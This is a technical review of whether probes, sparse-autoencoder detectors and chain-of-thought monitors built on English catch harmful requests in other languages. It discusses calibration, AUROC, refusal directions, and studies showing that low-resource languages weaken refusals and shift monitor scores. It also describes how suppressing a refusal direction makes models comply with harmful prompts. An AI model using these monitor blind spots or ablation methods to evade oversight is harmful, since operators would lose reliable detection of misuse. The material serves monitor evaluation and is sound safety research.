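# Whether probes, sparse-autoencoder monitors and chain-of-thought oversight work across languages

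## What the monitors read and how their success is measured

A safety monitor checks a language model's prompts, internal computation or output while the model is in use, and raises an alarm at signs of misuse or misbehaviour. The alarm may block a response, send it to a human reviewer or start a slower, more careful check. Developers want monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not proved reliable enough on its own. They build and test most monitors on English text, but users write in many languages, and some models reason in a language the user did not choose. How well a monitor built on English handles a prompt in Swahili, or several pages of reasoning in Chinese, depends partly on what the monitor reads and partly on how success is measured.

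### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a vector of numbers, and each layer adds an adjustment to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model that several multilingual studies use, has 28 layers, and each activation has 3,584 numbers. Activations are the same size for a Swahili prompt and its English translation, so the same monitor can run on both, but its scores may not mean the same thing in each language.

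A linear probe is a simple classifier on those vectors. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind trained linear and more elaborate probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers run a prompt through Gemini 2.5 Flash, take one vector per token at a layer near the middle of the model and use the probe to reduce these vectors to a single score. If the score passes a threshold, the system can start a mitigation before the model continues its answer. The model computes the vectors anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, whereas having a second model of similar size read every conversation could double the total. The work informed probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

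A probe's error rate depends heavily on how its token scores are combined into one score. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14% of short attack prompts but 99% of attacks inside very long ones, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. Using only the highest token score avoids this dilution, but one probe that did so raised false alarms on 82% of long harmless prompts.

Many multilingual studies use something simpler. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, average the activations of harmful prompts (μ_H), subtract the average for harmless prompts (μ_N) and scale the difference to length one:

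v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

The harmfulness direction, v, points from the average activation for harmless prompts towards the average for harmful ones. A prompt's harmfulness score is s = h · v, where h is the activation at its final token, and it measures the prompt's position along that direction. A refusal direction is one that changes whether the model refuses when it is added or removed. The same vector can be both a harmfulness direction, which tells prompts apart, and a refusal direction, which changes the model's behaviour.

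A probe on the prompt's final token can show how the model has interpreted the request, but not whether the model then complied. Other designs cover more than the prompt. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ran OpenAI's probes on passages in English and other languages, including some whole conversations with the assistant's replies.

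### Features from a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in an activation seldom correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and a detector can then use the features instead of the raw numbers.

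Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, a vendor's account from 2025, describes a detector of personal data in English and Japanese messages. Each message goes through Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs beside the one answering the user. For every token, the system takes the activation at the end of layer 12. The autoencoder's encoder multiplies it by a matrix and keeps only the largest results, which leaves a list of 32,768 features, nearly all at zero. An ordinary classifier uses this list to label the token as part of a name, an address, a phone number or an email address, or none of these. Tillman and Mossing classified whole passages instead. They took each feature's highest value in the passage, kept the features that differed most between the two classes and fitted a linear classifier to them.

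Researchers disagree about whether adding a sparse autoencoder improves monitoring. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found no improvement over ordinary probing methods on more than 100 datasets, while researchers at Goodfire and OpenAI report gains on their own tasks. To work across languages, the classifier must also rely on features that activate when the same content appears in another language, such as Japanese.

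### Written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought (CoT) before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) defines a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads this text, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. The monitor is usually another language model told what to look for, though a person can also do the job. A fast monitor can finish in time to block an action before it takes effect.

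A model's chain of thought can reveal its reasoning on hard tasks because the model needs the text to solve them. Within a single pass, information in the standard architecture only moves up the layers, so any sufficiently long series of steps has to go through written tokens at some point. On easier tasks, a model may merely tend to think out loud, which is a weaker reason to expect the text to be informative. Neither consideration ensures that people can understand the tokens. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the habits of human language that models acquire from their training text, and they warn that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer could weaken those habits. The argument also applies to reasoning in other languages, such as Chinese, provided the monitor can read them.

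Whether a chain of thought is legible depends on who is reading it. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, grade legibility from 0 to 4. They give a 0 to a chain in a different language from the prompt, because they assume that the first person to check it is the person who wrote the prompt. The same chain can still earn full marks for coverage, which measures whether all the necessary steps are there, if a translation would reveal them. A legibility score of 0 can therefore mean either gibberish or clear Chinese, and translation helps only with the second. In their tests, DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese regardless of the user's language, but its average legibility was 99.2% of the maximum, so the switches must have been rare on those benchmarks.

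Emmons and colleagues distinguish monitorability from faithfulness. Faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what determined the answer, while monitorability is only whether a monitor can use the text to catch misbehaviour. The distinction matters in a new language, where detections may drop because the monitor reads the language badly or because the model writes down less of what drives its answer.

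### How studies group languages

Models learn from far more text in some languages than in others. Since developers seldom publish their training mixtures, Aziz and colleagues use each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, as a stand-in:

| Resource tier | Share of Common Crawl | Languages in their study |
|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
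| Medium | 0.1–1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Greek, Hebrew, Hindi, Persian |
| Low | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

They call this a coarse proxy, and the cut-offs are conventions. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) takes its tiers from classifications tied to the training data of a translation model, NLLB-200. The two schemes agree on every non-English language that both studies cover.

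Languages also differ in tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer needs per word. Balani and Panda count tokens per word of the English original, which makes languages with different scripts and word boundaries comparable. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they measured 1.07 for Mandarin and 8.19 for Telugu, so a ten-word English request becomes about 11 tokens in Mandarin and 82 in Telugu. They suggest that splitting a request into so many tokens may weaken the signal at the final token, but they treat fertility as a correlate of monitor failure, not an established cause. A language's fertility also depends on the tokenizer. Hindi and Amharic have nearly the same fertility on Qwen (5.34 and 5.16), but on Aya Expanse, another open multilingual model, Amharic needs about twice as many tokens per word as Hindi.

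### Scores, thresholds and alarms

Most of these monitors produce a score, and an operator picks the threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Recall is the share of harmful cases that trigger the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the threshold raises both, so calibration means choosing a balance between them. That choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack because attacks are very rare. Korbak and colleagues point out that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful if a false alarm only makes the model try again.

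AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, leaves the threshold out. It is the probability that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

Here S⁺ is the score of a harmful case and S⁻ that of a harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Researchers like this measure because it lets them compare monitors without agreeing on a threshold, but a deployed monitor needs one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a monitor with a high AUROC can still miss many cases once a threshold is set, though its benchmarks don't compare languages. A monitor for high-stakes inputs had an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the positives at a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms. Another, for agents under attack through their tools, had an AUROC of 0.922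 but caught none of 38 cases.

AUROC also depends on which harmless requests are in the test. Ordinary requests are easy to tell from harmful ones, but this is much harder for hard negatives, which are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones (for example, a student asking how a famous data breach worked). The same monitor can therefore have very different AUROCs on two tests in the same language.

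### A shifted threshold and a lost separation

An invented example shows how a change of language can affect these numbers. Suppose a probe's scores on harmless and harmful English prompts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold of 1.64 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. In language B, both means fall by 1. In language C, the harmless mean stays at 0 and the harmful mean falls to 1.

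| | Harmless mean | Harmful mean | AUROC | False alarms at 1.64 | Recall at 1.64 | Best recall at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 5% | 91% | 91% |
| Language B | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.4% | 64% | 91% |
| Language C | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 26% |

The probe ranks prompts in language B exactly as well as in English, and moving the threshold to 0.64 restores its English performance. At the original threshold, it misses over a third of harmful prompts in language B. The operator may well not notice, because there are also fewer false alarms to prompt complaints. Pooling English and language B into one test set would hardly help reveal the problem, because the combined AUROC is still 0.97.

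The monitor can't be fixed this way in language C. At a 5% false-alarm rate, no threshold catches more than 26% of harmful prompts. To restore 91% recall, the operator would have to lower the threshold to −0.36, and the monitor would then flag 64% of harmless prompts. Only a better score would help, which could come from a different probe or layer, or from a model that represents the language better.

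Both patterns appear in measured data. Aziz and colleagues report downward shifts in low-resource languages, and Balani and Panda report that separation is lost in those languages when the harmless prompts are hard negatives.

Even the easy repair, resetting the threshold, needs data. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples. The chance that the true false-alarm rate still exceeds 5% is then at most 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. Gao therefore gives 59 examples as the minimum for a 5% limit with 95% confidence; a 10% limit needs 29. Aziz and colleagues calibrate their main method on 32 harmless examples per language, which by this standard could support a 10% limit but not a 5% one. They aimed for a good balance of recall and precision, which is a less demanding goal. Gao's figure also assumes that live traffic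 resembles the calibration examples, which is a strong assumption in a language where the only examples are machine translations of English prompts.

### Three meanings of "works across languages"

A claim that a monitor works across languages may mean that it still ranks harmful cases above harmless ones within the new language. AUROC for each language tests this, and language B passes. The claim may also mean that the threshold chosen for English gives roughly the same recall and false-positive rate in the new language, a test that language B fails. A CoT monitor that returns only yes or no doesn't produce a ranking, so it can be compared across languages only by its recall and false-positive rate.

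Working across languages may also mean that the monitor still flags the same behaviour, which is harder to establish because the behaviour can change with the language. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% of the same prompts in low-resource ones. A prompt monitor with equal recall in English and Swahili would then give unequal protection, since a harmful request it misses in Swahili is much more likely to get an answer. Mistranslation can also distort the measured recall. If the Swahili version of a harmful request comes out garbled or harmless, the monitor may be right not to flag it, but the test will still count a miss.

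## Studies of what language models share between languages

A probe trained only on English examples can detect harmful requests in Swahili only if such requests affect the model's activations in similar ways in both languages. There is a good deal of evidence that language models reuse internal representations across languages for word meanings, grammar and refusal. Few of the researchers who found this were studying monitors, though, and a shared concept is not enough for an English monitor to work in another language.

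### Word meanings

Meta trained Llama 2, a family of open models, on text that was about 90% English, but the models can handle many other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked whether they do so by turning everything into English internally. The researchers wrote prompts with one obvious next word, such as a list of French words with Chinese translations that stops before the last translation. At each layer they applied the logit lens, which converts the layer's activation into a next-word prediction as if it came from the final layer. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle layers, and the Chinese word became more probable than the English one only towards the final layers.

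Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers work with concepts, and that these concepts are closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They think this is more likely than the popular reading, that the model works in English and translates at the end. The logit lens can't determine which reading is right, because it shows what an observer can decode from an activation but not what the model does with it.

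Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, copied activations from one run of Llama 2 7B into another, a method called activation patching. The first run was translating "book" from German into Italian, and the second was translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. When the researchers copied the final token's activation at an early layer, the second run still produced the Chinese word for lemon. When they copied it between about layers 12 and 16, the second run produced the Italian word for lemon, and at later layers it produced the Italian word for book. The output language therefore reaches the final token a few layers before the concept does, so patching between those points can change the language without changing the concept.

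The same result would fit a model that stores "book" separately for each language and has learned to map between pairs of languages. In such a model, averaging the activations for "book" across several languages should produce a useless mixture. Dumas and colleagues found that using the average improved the model's translations, which is hard to explain unless the languages share most of the representation. They report similar behaviour in six other models.

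*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) makes the broader claim that inputs with the same meaning have similar activations in a model's middle layers, whether they arrive in English, in another language or as images. Interventions that use English can also steer how the model processes the others. The early work is encouraging for monitoring but only indirectly relevant to it, because Wendler's and Dumas's experiments mostly used single common words, which are much simpler than a request for help with fraud.

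### Grammatical features

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, studied properties of whole sentences, such as tense, number and gender. They compared Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, with Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept in each language, using middle-layer activations on grammatically annotated sentences in those 23 languages. They also trained a sparse autoencoder at that layer and estimated which 32 of its features most influenced each probe.

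The lists for different languages overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features on all the lists divided by the number on at least one. For two languages, 50% would mean that about 21 of the 32 features appear on both lists. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was similar in the two models, so it doesn't seem to require a balanced mixture of languages in training, at least when the training set is very large.

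A feature can appear on two languages' lists without affecting the probes much, so Brinkmann and colleagues ran an ablation test, removing features from the activations and checking whether the probes still worked. Removing every feature on the lists of at least two languages lowered the Llama 3 probes' average performance to 61%, which they describe as near chance. Two languages is a low threshold for calling a feature multilingual, but removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered performance nearly as far, to 64%. The probes therefore rely mostly on a fairly small set of very general features.

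The test is less like a monitor than it appears, because Brinkmann and colleagues used a separate probe for each language rather than running an English probe on Turkish. Two probes can draw on the same 20 features but weight them differently, and then neither would work well in the other's language. The subject matter also differs from a monitor's. Nearly every sentence marks number or tense, so a model sees many examples in training, whereas harmful requests are rarer and their boundaries are vaguer.

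Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the value of a single shared feature while Llama 3 was translating between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, usually without affecting other grammatical properties. It failed for some concepts, and sometimes the model produced nonsense. They also found features that strongly influenced a probe but had little effect on what the model wrote, and suspect that representing a concept and using it in generation are partly separate. A prompt monitor depends on how the model represents a concept, so changes in the model's output may be an imperfect guide to how well the monitor would work.

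Such sharing may be weaker in some languages because of how it develops during training. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on six saved stages of a small model that learned mainly from English and Japanese. At the earliest stages, features responded to random fragments of both languages. Midway through training, more features belonged to one language, and many of those that the researchers examined by hand responded to a particular word. The share of mixed features later rose again, and these features responded to the same meaning in both languages, such as passages that define a term. If other languages follow this order, a model might never reach the last stage for a language with very little training text. This is speculation, since the model was trained on 592 billion tokens of Japanese and the researchers did not examine its rarer languages.

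### What stays specific to a language

A model also has to represent which language it is processing, and it does so in the same activations that a probe reads. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched Llama 3.2 1B for features that respond to one of 15 languages and hardly at all to the rest. They found 540 among roughly two million, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Checking which of the 540 were active identified a text's language about as well as a standard language-identification tool.

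The count of 540 features is a poor measure of how much of a model is specific to a language. A feature counted only if it was active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language. These thresholds select features that mean roughly "this is Hindi". They would miss a feature that responds only to threats in Hindi, which is the kind that would cause problems for an English monitor.

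Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found language-specific features in Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1-8B by comparing each feature's average value in one language with its average in nine others. Removing the top two features for a language made the model much worse at predicting text in that language but had little effect on other languages. When a French or Korean noun was placed at the end of a Spanish sentence, it activated the Spanish features more, and its own language's features less, than it did alone. This effect was larger in deeper layers, and larger for French than for Korean. A token's language signal thus depends on the surrounding text as well as the word itself, so it can change from one token to the next in mixed-language text.

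In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) mapped the layers at which a model determines what to write and in which language. They found passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, then copied the final token's activation from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied an activation from a successful translation of a different passage. If the control works equally well, the copied activation must supply something other than the passage's content.

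In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, patches at layers 15 and 16 switched the output to English regardless of which passage they came from. The passage's content started to affect the output at layer 17. On a four-option reading-comprehension test, patches from the correct passage gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while patches from other passages stayed near chance. Output languages other than English mostly became fixed at layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5-9B-Base and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same order at different depths, but the changes in Llama were more gradual.

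This order seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues' finding that the output language, Italian, was set before the concept. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because Qian and Scherrer also report early switches to high-resource languages in Latin script, and their late switches involved different scripts or closely related languages such as Ukrainian and Russian. Only Qian and Scherrer's results include a range of layers where the final token already carries content but the output language can still change. In both studies, though, content takes effect at the final token only from about the middle of the network, so a probe that reads content from that token would probably do badly at much earlier layers.

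Qian and Scherrer's work with sparse autoencoders suggests that a model may not use the information a detector can read from it. In Gemma, copying whole activations switched 76–97% of outputs to English, but changing the features associated with the languages had no effect. The 50 most relevant features captured only about half of the direction responsible for the switch. For related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish, features captured over 90% of the difference, but changing them at the final token did not change the output language either. The researchers intervened only at that token and used models without instruction training, and the autoencoders for Qwen and Llama were too inaccurate to confirm the result.

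### Refusal directions in other languages

None of the experiments above involved harmful requests. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusal has a common cause in different languages. They machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages and computed a refusal direction for each language, using the same difference of averages as for the harmfulness direction. If a model's refusals in German depend on the English direction, suppressing that direction should reduce them and strengthening it should increase them.

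Both predictions held. Suppressing the English direction greatly increased compliance with harmful requests in the other languages, across four families of models. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one in the three models where the researchers tested them. Strengthening a direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where the three models complied with 57–83% of harmful prompts before any intervention, and strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance only from 58% to 28%.

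Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by geometry. The refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel, meaning that their cosine similarity (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for vectors at right angles) is high. They also found that harmful and harmless prompts form looser groups outside English, and they blame this for the success of harmful requests in other languages. Their measure is the silhouette score, which compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were:

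| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance with harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

English stands out, but the explanation fits the rest of the table poorly. Yoruba's groups are better separated than German's, yet behaviour is far worse in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to harmful Yoruba prompts forming a compact group in the wrong place.

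The silhouette score is also a poor guide to how well a probe would perform. It uses distances between whole activations, so it is lowered by differences in topic and wording that a probe would ignore. If a probe separates two groups by three standard deviations, its AUROC is 0.98. But if the activations also vary by one standard deviation in each of 99 other dimensions, the silhouette score is only about 0.02. Low scores outside English are a reason to test monitors in those languages, but they don't show that the monitors will fail.

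The parallel directions also call for caution because, before computing them, the researchers discarded harmful prompts that the model leaned towards answering. The directions therefore describe the harmful prompts that a model already tends to refuse, but a monitor is most useful for the harmful prompts that it doesn't tend to refuse.

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, as Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, points out. She repeated the work on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Without any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When compliance is already 92%, even a perfect intervention can add only eight points, so Ivanova measures the share of the available room that it uses:

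Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate. A value of 1 means that suppressing the direction eliminated every remaining refusal, and a negative value means that refusals increased. Her compliance rates give the following values:

| Source of the direction | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
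| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction affects refusal in all four languages, which supports Wang and colleagues. But Bashkir's direction has almost no effect in English, and in Bashkir itself it makes the model refuse more. Suppressing Tajik's direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusal do not reliably change behaviour anywhere, which is too strong for Tajik. Her description of transfer as graded fits the table better.

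Strengthening the English direction gave a similar gradient. Compliance fell to 1% in Belarusian but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

How closely a language's refusal direction matched the English one did not predict these effects well. At layer 30, where Ivanova took the directions, Belarusian's was close to the English one, while Bashkir's was almost exactly at right angles to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. Yet suppressing the English direction still eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir. The similarity was higher at other layers, peaking around layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik, so these languages do seem to have something like the English refusal signal at a different depth. The results for Yoruba also differ between the two studies. Its direction was roughly parallel to the English one in Wang's three models and far from it in Ivanova's.

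Ivanova tested one model and checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, which she says helps least with Bashkir. She also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, so the high compliance rates in Bashkir and Tajik may include confused replies to badly translated requests as well as real help.

### Offset, strength and direction

A simple formula helps connect these findings to a monitor. For a prompt in language L, write the activation as

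h = b_L + y · a_L · u_L + ε

The language offset, b_L, is the average activation for harmless prompts in language L. The label y is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. Harmfulness adds a signal of strength a_L along the unit vector u_L. The noise, ε, covers everything else about the prompt and averages zero. Dumas and colleagues use a similar sum of a concept part and a language part to illustrate how activations would look if a model represented the two independently. Real activations are more complicated than this sum. In particular, Deng's mixed sentences suggest that the offset varies within a text.

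Now take a probe whose weights w have length one and point along the English direction. Its score is w · h, so harmless prompts in language L score w · b_L on average. Harmful prompts score higher by a_L cos θ_L, where θ_L is the angle between the English direction and the direction in L. If the scores in each group are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_L, then

AUROC = Φ( a_L cos θ_L / (√2 σ_L) )

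where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The offset does not appear in this formula at all, so a change in the offset alone produces the pattern of language B in the previous section.

The same invented probe, with an English signal of three standard deviations, shows what each kind of change does:

| Change from English | Harmless mean | Strength | Angle | AUROC of the English probe | AUROC of a new probe trained in L |
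|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Offset | −1 | 3 | 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Strength | 0 | 1 | 0° | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Direction | 0 | 3 | 70.5° | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Direction, right angle | 0 | 3 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A changed offset is the easiest problem to fix, since an operator only has to reset the threshold using harmless prompts. The reset would be unnecessary if the language part of an activation were always at right angles to the concept part, as in the illustration by Dumas and colleagues, because w · b_L would then be the same in every language. The downward shifts that Aziz and colleagues measured in low-resource languages suggest that the two parts are not always at right angles, though a weaker signal would also lower the scores of harmful prompts.

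A weaker signal and a rotated direction can give the English probe the same AUROC in a new language, but they need different remedies. If the direction is rotated, all the information is still present, and a new probe trained on that language recovers it. More training data in the language does not help when the signal is weak, because there is less information to find at that layer.

Rotation can also make a probe measure the wrong property. Suppose that the harmfulness direction in language L is at right angles to the English one, and that medical vocabulary in L raises the score on the English direction by two standard deviations. At the English threshold of 1.64 standard deviations, the monitor would flag 64% of harmless medical questions but only 5% of harmful requests on other subjects. The operator would see many alarms, nearly all of them about medicine.

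It is hard to tell from Ivanova's measurements whether the direction is rotated in Bashkir or the signal is weak, because either can produce a cosine similarity near zero. For example, a researcher might estimate the direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts when the true direction is identical to the English one and the signal is one standard deviation strong. If the noise were equal and independent in each of 3,584 dimensions (the size of an activation in Qwen2.5-7B), the estimated direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true one. Real noise is spread much less evenly across dimensions, so the effect is probably smaller in practice. Still, Ivanova describes the directions from Bashkir and Tajik as too weak or noisy, and a poor estimate would explain why the Bashkir direction fails in Bashkir when the English one works there.

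The formula also shows why intervention studies are an incomplete test of monitoring. A monitor depends on the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along a direction. Suppressing the direction removes the signal along it, whether strong or weak, so the intervention succeeds if the model's refusals depend on the direction, even when the gap is small. Strengthening the direction adds the same amount to both groups and leaves the gap unchanged. Interventions are therefore good evidence that two languages use the same direction, but very little evidence of how strong the signal is in each language.

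### From shared concepts to a working monitor

The usual argument for relying on English monitors depends on unstated premises, some of which have much stronger evidence than others. The argument is that the model has one concept of harm for all languages and the probe detects that concept, so the probe works in every language. Each step assumes something about offset, strength or direction.

The best-supported premise is that the direction stays about the same across languages. Wang and colleagues found this in 14 languages, using both causal tests and geometry, and Ivanova found it in Belarusian. The premise is doubtful at best for Bashkir and Tajik at the layer where an English probe would sit, and whether it holds for Yoruba depends on the model. Similarity peaked at other layers in Bashkir and Tajik, so a developer who picks the best layer for English may be picking a poor one for those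 two languages.

A direction shared between languages helps a probe work across them only if the probe has learned that direction. Harmful requests in English training data may also share particular words or a certain tone, and a probe can score well by relying on these instead. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their probes relied mainly on widely shared features, even though nothing in the training required it. This is reassuring, but their probes were for grammar, and nobody in these studies ran the same test on harmfulness.

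There is much less evidence that the signal is about as strong in other languages as in English. The experiments on words and grammar don't address this. Silhouette scores are lower outside English in all three of Wang's models, and in Ivanova's they fall from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian and 0.05 in Bashkir. These drops are consistent with a weaker signal, but silhouette scores also depend on many other things, so they can't replace a comparison of harmful and harmless scores along the probe's direction.

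A threshold set in English carries over to another language only if the offset along the probe's direction also stays the same. None of these studies measured whether it does. The offset probably shifts somewhat, because middle and late layers have many language-specific features, and an operator would be unwise to assume that it stays fixed.

The refusal direction has the best evidence of being shared between languages, so using it as a monitor might avoid some of these problems, but it would be weakest on the harmful requests that the model answers. Wang and colleagues found that harmful prompts which got past refusal lie between the refused prompts and the harmless ones, so the monitor would score them lower than other harmful prompts. They also cite work showing that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal and at an earlier stage, so a probe for harmfulness could still catch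 requests that the model fails to refuse. Whether it would do so in languages such as Tajik depends on how strongly the model encodes harmfulness in those languages, which the refusal experiments didn't measure.

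## Tests of English-trained harmfulness probes in other languages

In two 2026 studies, researchers trained harmfulness probes on English or other high-resource languages, then checked whether harmful prompts in low-resource languages still scored above harmless ones. The two teams disagree about languages such as Swahili and Amharic. Aziz and colleagues argue that models usually represent the harm in a prompt but fail to act on it, while Balani and Panda argue that the representation of harm deteriorates. Resetting the threshold of a probe trained on high-resource languages could let it catch many of the harmful requests that a model wrongly answers if the harm is still represented, but would help much less if the representation has deteriorated.

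### Refusals fall but scores still separate

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic, the answer doesn't reveal whether the model missed the harm or noticed it and answered anyway. To find out, Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, the machine-translated prompts that Wang and colleagues had used to study refusal directions, to 23 languages. They first measured how often three models refused:

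| Model | Harmful prompts refused, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless prompts refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |

The low-resource averages conceal cases in which Qwen's refusals had little to do with harm. In Amharic it refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones, and in Yoruba 43.5% and 39.8%. GPT-4o-mini classified which responses were refusals. The researchers checked 600 low-resource responses by hand and disagreed with its classification on 45, including 32 answers it had counted as refusals. The true refusal rates are therefore probably a little lower than reported.

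Aziz and colleagues computed a single harmfulness direction from prompts in all ten high-resource languages, so it is not strictly an English probe. In each model, they used the layer where removing the direction from the activations reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama). Removing it there cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction contributes to refusal. When they scored a separate set of test prompts along this direction, AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance even in the worst low-resource results. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss more of them.

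A high AUROC for a whole language doesn't show that the model recognised the particular prompts it answered. Suppose the model refuses a share r of harmful prompts and the AUROC over all harmful prompts is A. Even if every refused prompt outranks every harmless one, the AUROC for the unrefused prompts is at least

(A − r) / (1 − r)

Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts in Amharic, so an overall AUROC of 0.85 would guarantee an AUROC of at least 0.84 on the unrefused prompts. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Swahili, so even an overall AUROC of 0.95 would guarantee only 0.64 or higher on the unrefused prompts. The argument is therefore strongest where refusal has almost disappeared.

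Another of their experiments gives a rough estimate of how many unrefused prompts a classifier can recognise as harmful. The researchers built a classifier from the high-resource directions, calibrated it with a few dozen prompts in each low-resource language, and added the harmfulness direction whenever it flagged a prompt. The classifier missed 15% of harmful low-resource prompts in Qwen, 9% in Gemma and 32% in Llama. Without the intervention, the models failed to refuse 71%, 30% and 68%, respectively. The classifier therefore recognised at least 78% of the unrefused prompts in Qwen, 68% in Gemma and 52% in Llama, even if every prompt it missed was among them. So a classifier could detect harm in at least half of the prompts each model failed to refuse, though it had some help from examples in the same language.

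The same experiment suggests that models can fail to refuse for reasons other than a low score. With the direction added, Qwen still failed to refuse 30% of the harmful low-resource prompts that the classifier had correctly flagged, including 62% of those in Amharic. Llama failed to refuse 39%, and Gemma under 1%. Aziz's diagnosis that models fail to act on what they represent is therefore more convincing for Qwen and Llama than for Gemma, where nearly all the remaining failures were on prompts that the classifier had missed.

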